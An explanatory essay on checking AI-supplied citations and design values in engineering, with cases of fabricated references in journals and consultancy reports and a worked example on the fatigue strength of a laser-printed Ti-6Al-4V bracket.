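Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, once missed one in his own work after using an AI tool to polish a journal commentary. He knew that models invent references, as he told Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he therefore checked every citation over several rounds of revision. The tool had still inserted a fabricated reference, which, according to CBS News, passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

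It isn't clear whether the tool added the reference before or after his last check. Either way, ordinary software could have compared the reference list before and after each edit and shown him the new entry. The same comparison works for design values, and any value that changes after review should go back to the reviewer.

Asking a chatbot to do the final check is no substitute for human review. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a published paper that cited an article its supposed author never wrote. The journal's editor-in-chief said the last two authors to edit the paper had used ChatGPT to check the references.

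### Two consultancy reports

In October 2025, the consultancy KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks the report's 45 citations. Five were accurate, 28 pointed to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero also judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the claims, seven partly supported them and 14 did not. One source cited as evidence of AI agents was about human agents. Another was a railway company's press release from 2019 that didn't mention AI.

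GPTZero sells the citation checker it used, so it has an interest in finding errors, but some of the organisations mentioned in the report also objected. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* names the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), it remains unconfirmed which AI system was involved and how far KPMG relied on it.

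Deloitte had already given the Australian government a refund over AI-generated content in a report the government had paid for, according to Page (2026) in *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that don't exist. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

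In both consultancy cases, outsiders found the errors because they could read the reports. Most engineering calculations stay inside a company, so a similar mistake in a design could go unnoticed until a part fails a test or breaks in service.

### Who answers for the number

An engineer who signs a design takes responsibility for the values in it, even if another person or an agent found them. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects they lack competence in, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. If an engineer can't say where a conductivity value came from or which direction in the material it applies to, it's hard to argue that the work was under their control.

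Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, tested an agent on a structural analysis task at the aerospace manufacturer GKN. The agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input data and writes code to run the company's verified tools. The engineers define the goal, review the plan, supervise the run and validate the results. The researchers base this division of work on the AI policies and standards of certification bodies in aerospace and the car industry.

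Two of their requirements are especially useful for design values. Each output must be traceable to the step that produced it, so that a second engineer can check it and a third approve it. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or design procedure must trigger a new test on the same cases. An approval based on one model's performance therefore doesn't carry over when the supplier updates the model.

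The agent met the experts' acceptance criteria in all ten repeated runs, even though the inputs had unexpected formats, units and names. But Pradas Gómez and colleagues warn that removing routine work can leave engineers with an "exhausting supervisory role". Engineers in that role may pay less attention to the designs they still sign.

Scientific publishing has a similar dispute about responsibility. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two former medical-journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara. They hold authors responsible for everything in a paper and want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks retraction should depend on how much the results rely on the citation. Resnik's test makes sense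 for deciding whether to recall a design, but the engineer is responsible for the faulty value whether or not the design is recalled.

### A review that people can sustain

Suppose a design uses 120 values from the literature and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 20 hours, and the last few would probably get less attention than the first. If only 12 of the values could be wrong by enough to use up the design's margin, one person can check those in two hours, and software can check most of the rest. The reviewer should also check any value where an error could contribute to a failure that injures someone, even if the value's estimated effect is small.

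For each value, the screen should show the quotation, an image of the page it came from, the conditions in the source and the conditions in the specification. The agent's explanation can wait until the reviewer has decided. It's also worth hiding the agent's number at first and asking the reviewer to enter the value, unit, direction and temperature from the page. Software then compares the two entries. This takes slightly longer than clicking "approve", but the reviewer has to look at the source to complete it.

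*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The errors should resemble those that agents make:

| Planted error | What the reviewer has to notice |
|---|---|
| The value from the next row of the table | The sample's name |
| An in-plane conductivity labelled "through the thickness" | The direction in the caption |
| A number that the paper quotes from another work | The reference beside it |
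| A value at 25 °C for a design at 100 °C | The temperature in the methods section |

A perfect score on only a few planted errors is weak evidence that a reviewer catches nearly all errors. A reviewer who catches a share d of errors will catch all ten of ten with probability d¹⁰, which is 5 percent when d is 0.74. A perfect score on ten errors is therefore good evidence only that the reviewer catches more than about 74 percent. It takes 30 out of 30 to show a rate above about 90 percent. A team can pool results over several months to get that many planted errors.

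Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert, since reviewers no longer go weeks without finding anything. The software has to label the planted errors where the reviewer can't see the labels, and remove the errors before release. Otherwise, a planted error could put a wrong value into a design.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that reviewers have the relevant expertise, don't benefit from approving the output and don't have to meet volume targets. An engineer whose project is late is therefore a poor choice as the sole reviewer of its design values.

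### The cost to reviewers, and what software can take over

One objection is that the agent saves time for whoever asks the question but creates work for whoever checks the answer. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). A design team that uses an agent to look up three times as many values could likewise end up with more wrong values, even if its error rate falls.

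Software can take over the tests that don't need judgement, such as resolving identifiers, matching quotations and converting units. People are still needed, partly because someone has to check the references that the software flags. According to *HALLMARK*, the test of citation checkers described earlier, if 2 percent of references are invented, the best checkers flag 6 to 10 references for each invented one they find. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, finding one invented reference takes 30 to 50 minutes. The most aggressive checkers flag more than 35 references for each invented one, which would take about three hours to check.

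Language models can also look for mistakes in the source papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI papers. People confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent, so most of its flags are worth a reviewer's time. But when the researchers inserted 90 mistakes, it found only 60 percent of them, and 62 percent of those in tables and figures. Newer models may do better, but even if a checker like this finds no mistakes, that isn't a reason to skip human review of an important value.

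The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's output and 29.6 percent of the other's. The second system was probably better at indicating which answers were doubtful. A company comparing agents should therefore measure how much review each one needs as well as its accuracy.

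If the reviewers still can't keep up, the team should have the agent submit fewer values. Unreviewed values can wait in a queue, which may delay the design but keeps them out of automated steps.

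## Worked example of a fatigue strength for a printed titanium bracket

Suppose a company wants to print a titanium bracket that will carry a repeated load. An agent has to find the metal's fatigue strength in published papers, and an optimiser will then use it to set the bracket's thickness. The bracket and the agent's behaviour are invented, but the papers and their measurements are real.

Metal under repeated load can break at a stress it would easily carry once. Its *fatigue strength* is the highest stress it survives for a stated number of load cycles. Fatigue strength depends on the *stress ratio*, R, which is the lowest stress in each cycle divided by the highest. At R = 0.1, the stress varies between 10 and 100 percent of its maximum and never changes direction. At R = −1, the load reverses fully.

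### The specification

The alloy, Ti-6Al-4V, is titanium with about 6 percent aluminium and 4 percent vanadium. The printer melts metal powder with a laser, layer by layer, and leaves a rough surface where cracks can start. The company will heat the bracket to relieve internal stresses. It won't machine the surface or use hot isostatic pressing, which closes pores inside the metal with heat and high gas pressure.

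| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Fatigue strength, as the maximum stress in each cycle, in megapascals (MPa) |
| Material | Ti-6Al-4V printed by laser from powder |
| Surface | As printed, with no machining, grinding, polishing or etching |
| Treatment | Stress relief only, without hot isostatic pressing |
| Loading | R = 0.1 at room temperature |
| Life | 10⁷ (ten million) cycles |
| Average or bound | A lower bound if the data allow one, otherwise the average and spread |
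| Inadmissible | Any source that omits the surface, treatment, stress ratio or cycle count |
| If nothing qualifies | "Not found", with the nearest misses |

The surface and the heat treatment need separate rows because "as-built" can refer to either. The review *Mechanical and Fatigue Properties of a Laser Powder Bed Fusion Ti6Al4V Alloy* (Žnidarič, Nečemer and Glodež, 2026) lists some specimens as both "as-built" and "mechanically polished". These had no heat treatment, but their surfaces were smooth. An agent that searched only for "as-built" could return their values for a bracket with a rough surface.

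### What the search returns

The agent finds this review, an open dataset and four experimental papers. The dataset, *Dataset on Fatigue Results and Fatigue Fracture Initiation Site Characterization* (2026), covers 175 specimens of stress-relieved Ti-6Al-4V, all tested at R = 0.1 and none of them pressed. It cannot be used for this bracket because a contractor ground every specimen smooth so that the researchers could study defects inside the metal.

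*Effects of Defects in Laser Additive Manufactured Ti-6Al-4V on Fatigue Properties* (Wycisk, Solbach and colleagues, 2014) has the value that fits. It reports 210 MPa for specimens with the printed surface and 500 MPa for polished ones. It is a conference paper, and Žnidarič and colleagues excluded those from their review, which probably explains why neither figure is in the review's table of fatigue results.

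The review's table includes a later paper from the same group, *Fatigue Performance of Laser Additive Manufactured Ti–6Al–4V in Very High Cycle Fatigue* (Wycisk, Siddique and colleagues, 2015). The agent can find the 210 MPa value by following that paper's references, but only if it opens the 2014 paper. According to the 2015 paper's summary, cracks started at internal defects in all specimens. In the 2014 paper, every specimen with a printed surface cracked from the surface. An agent that read only the 2015 summary wouldn't learn that the group had tested rough specimens.

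### One reference repaired, one citation rejected

The agent credits the 210 MPa to a reference that mixes the two papers.

| Field | Agent's reference | Repaired reference |
|---|---|---|
| Title and first author | Those of the 2014 paper | Unchanged |
| Year | 2015 | 2014 |
| Journal | *Frontiers in Materials*, volume 2 | *Physics Procedia*, volume 56, pages 371–378 |
| DOI | Registered to the 2015 paper | Registered to the 2014 paper |

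The DOI resolves, and the first author matches. Without words such as "of" and "in", the two titles share 5 of 15 distinct words, a score of 0.33. That would pass the looser title threshold described earlier (0.3) but fail the stricter one (0.85). A title search then finds the correct details in the university library's record.

Copying the DOI's record into the reference would have made the reference consistent but wrong, because the DOI leads to the paper on pressed metal.

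The agent also gives a fatigue strength of 220 MPa at R = 0.1 for printed surfaces, citing *Influence of Inherent Surface and Internal Defects on Mechanical Properties* (Fousová, Vojtěch and colleagues, 2018). The paper exists and reports 220 ± 24 MPa for laser-printed specimens with untreated surfaces. But Fousová and colleagues tested at R = −1, so the engineer rejects the citation.

This mistake matters because 220 seems to confirm 210. The *stress amplitude*, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress, shows how different the two tests were:

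amplitude = maximum stress × (1 − R) / 2

The amplitude is 220 MPa in the test at R = −1 but only about 95 MPa in the one at R = 0.1. A common correction named after Goodman can give a rough comparison. It assumes that the amplitude a metal can survive falls in a straight line to zero as the average stress approaches the tensile strength. With a tensile strength of about 1,100 MPa, the equivalent maximum stress at R = 0.1 is

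1 / (0.45/220 + 0.55/1,100) ≈ 390 MPa

So the two papers may disagree by nearly a factor of two. Žnidarič and colleagues warn that such corrections need validation on comparable material, so 390 shouldn't go into the design either. Fousová and colleagues also used different specimens, which were heated to 820 °C, compared with 650 °C in the 2014 paper, and probably had smoother surfaces.

### The extracted values

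All the specimens in this table are laser-printed Ti-6Al-4V. The amplitudes come from the formula above.

| Source | Surface | Pressed? | R | Cycles | Maximum stress (MPa) | Amplitude (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wycisk and colleagues, 2014 | As printed | No | 0.1 | 10⁷, from the plot | 210 | 95 |
| Wycisk and colleagues, 2014 | Polished | No | 0.1 | 10⁷, from the plot | 500 | 225 |
| Wycisk and colleagues, 2015 | Machined and polished | Yes | 0.1 | 10⁷ | 680 ± 35 | 306 |
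| Wycisk and colleagues, 2015 | Machined and polished | Yes | −1 | 10⁷ | About 575 | 575 |
| Wycisk and colleagues, 2015 | Machined and polished | Yes | −1 | 10⁹ | 483 ± 16 | 483 |
| Fousová and colleagues | As printed | No | −1 | 10⁷ | 220 ± 24 | 220 |

Only the first row meets the specification. Its cycle count is uncertain because text extraction drops the number from the sentence that defines when a test ended. The limit is probably 10⁷ cycles, where the plot's axis ends, but a person should confirm it on the page.

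The agent should record 210 MPa as a strength at 10⁷ cycles. The 2014 paper calls it an "endurance limit", which suggests that the metal would survive any number of cycles at that stress. The 2015 results make this doubtful, because the strength of pressed metal fell from about 575 to 483 MPa, or 16 percent, between 10⁷ and 10⁹ cycles, with no sign of levelling off.

The introduction to the 2014 paper also mentions fatigue limits of 300 to 500 MPa at R = 0.1. Those come from earlier studies with various settings and treatments, so the agent leaves them out.

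### The wrong value in the bracket

Suppose the agent returns 680 MPa for the rough, unpressed bracket. This mistake is easy to make because the same group printed both sets of specimens with the same laser power, layer thickness and energy density, and tested them at the same stress ratio.

To keep the calculation simple, treat the bracket as a flat bar fixed at one end. The highest stress is at the fixed end:

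σ = 6FL / (bt²)

Here F is the largest load (500 newtons), L is its distance from the fixed end (60 millimetres), b is the width (30 millimetres) and t is the thickness. These values give a stress of 6,000/t² megapascals, with t in millimetres. The design has a safety factor of 1.5, so the optimiser may let the stress reach two thirds of the fatigue strength.

| | Right value | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|
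| Fatigue strength in the optimiser | 210 MPa | 680 MPa |
| Permitted stress | 140 MPa | 453 MPa |
| Thickness | 6.5 mm | 3.6 mm |
| Safety factor in the optimiser's report | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True safety factor | 1.5 | 0.46 |

The thicknesses are rounded, and the last row treats 210 MPa as the true strength. A bracket sized with the wrong value can carry only about 46 percent of its load for the required life. If the optimiser is set to minimise weight, the result looks excellent because the bar is 44 percent lighter.

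Žnidarič and colleagues cite tests at 400 MPa and R = 0.1 in which specimens, apparently rough ones, lasted roughly 45,000 to 130,000 cycles, depending on the build direction. The thin bracket is under higher stress. At one load cycle per second, it would probably break within a day or two, but it is meant to last almost four months.

A quick test of a prototype could miss the problem. The metal's yield strength is around 1,070 MPa, so the bracket would easily survive a single pull at full load. It might also survive 10,000 cycles. In *Understanding the fatigue behaviour of Ti–6Al–4V manufactured via various additive processes* (Ednie, Antonysamy and colleagues, 2024), a specimen with a printed surface lasted 20,104 cycles of bending at a maximum stress of 600 MPa.

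If the company wants a thinner bracket, machining is the better first step. Using the strength of 500 MPa for polished, unpressed metal, the formula gives a thickness of 4.2 millimetres. Pressing alone would help much less. In one experiment that Žnidarič and colleagues describe, pressing added about 240 MPa to the strength of polished specimens but only 40 to 65 MPa to that of rough ones. Those tests were at R = −1, so the gains can't simply be added to the 210 MPa.

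### Which check catches the error

| Check | Result for 680 MPa |
|---|---|
| The work exists | Pass |
| The quotation is in the document | Pass |
| The unit measures stress | Pass |
| The value is below the tensile strength | Pass |
| Stress ratio and cycle count match | Pass |
| Repeated extractions agree | Probably pass, since the number is in plain text |
| A second source agrees | Possible false pass |
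| Surface matches the specification | **Fail**: machined and polished |
| Treatment matches the specification | **Fail**: pressed |

The false pass could come from the review by Žnidarič and colleagues, which lists a bending test on printed surfaces at R = 0.1, with a stress amplitude of about 300 MPa at roughly 10⁷ cycles. That converts to a maximum stress of 667 MPa, within 2 percent of the wrong value.

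This entry is hard to reconcile with the specimen that Ednie and colleagues broke after 20,104 cycles at 600 MPa. In their experiment, a machined specimen survived 10⁷ cycles at the same stress. Different printing settings may explain part of the conflict, or the 300 MPa may be a mislabelled maximum stress. The engineer would have to read the original paper before counting this entry as a second source.

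Comparing the surface and treatment with the specification catches the error only if the agent took both from the paper. If it copied "as printed" from the request into the conditions field, the record would match the specification. Each condition therefore needs its own quotation from the paper. In the 2015 paper, the strength is in the results, but the surface finish is in the methods section, which describes specimens "finished with machining processes to final geometry".

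### The completed source record

| Field | Entry for the bracket |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "endurance limit of 210 MPa for 'as-built' and 500 MPa for polished specimens" |
| Place in the source | Wycisk and colleagues, 2014, page 373, section 3.1; DOI 10.1016/j.phpro.2014.08.120 |
| Unit | MPa, maximum stress |
| Material and printing | Ti-6Al-4V; 200 W laser, 30-micrometre layers, upright and at 45 degrees |
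| Surface | Untreated, average roughness 12 micrometres (page 372) |
| Treatment | 650 °C for 3 hours in vacuum; no pressing described |
| Loading | Along the specimen's axis, R = 0.1, 50 cycles per second; temperature not stated |
| Life | 10⁷ cycles, from the plot's axis; a person must confirm it |
| Statistic | Single reported limit, with no spread |
| Conversion | None |
| Derivation | Direct |
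| Checks passed | Work exists; quotation found; surface, treatment and stress ratio match |
| Checks open | Cycle count; test temperature; second source; lower bound |

The tests pulled the specimens along their length, but the bracket bends. Bending puts the highest stress on less of the metal, so specimens often last longer than they do when pulled. The difference may be small for rough surfaces. Ednie and colleagues found that their bending results for printed surfaces were close to another group's axial results, whereas their polished specimens did better in bending.

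### The release decision

| Value and use | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 210 MPa, preliminary run of the optimiser | Use within limits: printed surface, no pressing, R = 0.1, no more than 10⁷ cycles |
| 210 MPa, manufacture | Use after a test |
| 680 MPa, either use | Refuse |

The preliminary run can go ahead because it is easy to repeat. Manufacture has to wait for a test, partly because a single fatigue limit without a spread isn't enough to calculate a tolerance bound. The company's printer may also leave a different surface, and Žnidarič and colleagues note that prints with the same nominal energy density can still differ. Pressing the bracket wouldn't remove the need for a test, because the fatigue performance of pressed metal still depends on the quality of the original print, as Moran, Carrion and colleagues (2022) found in *Hot Isostatic Pressing for Fatigue Critical Additively Manufactured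 Ti-6Al-4V*.

The company should print test pieces on its own machine, with the same powder, settings, build direction and heat treatment as the bracket, and leave their surfaces as printed. The pieces should include surfaces that face downward during printing, which can be rougher. If 29 pieces all survive 10⁷ cycles at 210 MPa and R = 0.1, 210 MPa has the same assurance as a B-basis value, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At 50 cycles per second, each piece takes about 2.3 days, so one testing machine would need almost ten weeks to test all 29.

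If some pieces fail, the engineer has to lower the design strength and run the optimiser again. A strength of 180 MPa, for example, would require a thickness of 7.1 millimetres, only about 8 percent more than before.

The company also needs to test finished brackets, because the bar formula ignores bolt holes and sharp corners, which concentrate stress. A load that varies between 75 and 750 newtons would produce a stress of 210 MPa at the fixed end of the 6.5-millimetre design. Until both sets of results are in the source record, the software should block the bracket's production file.
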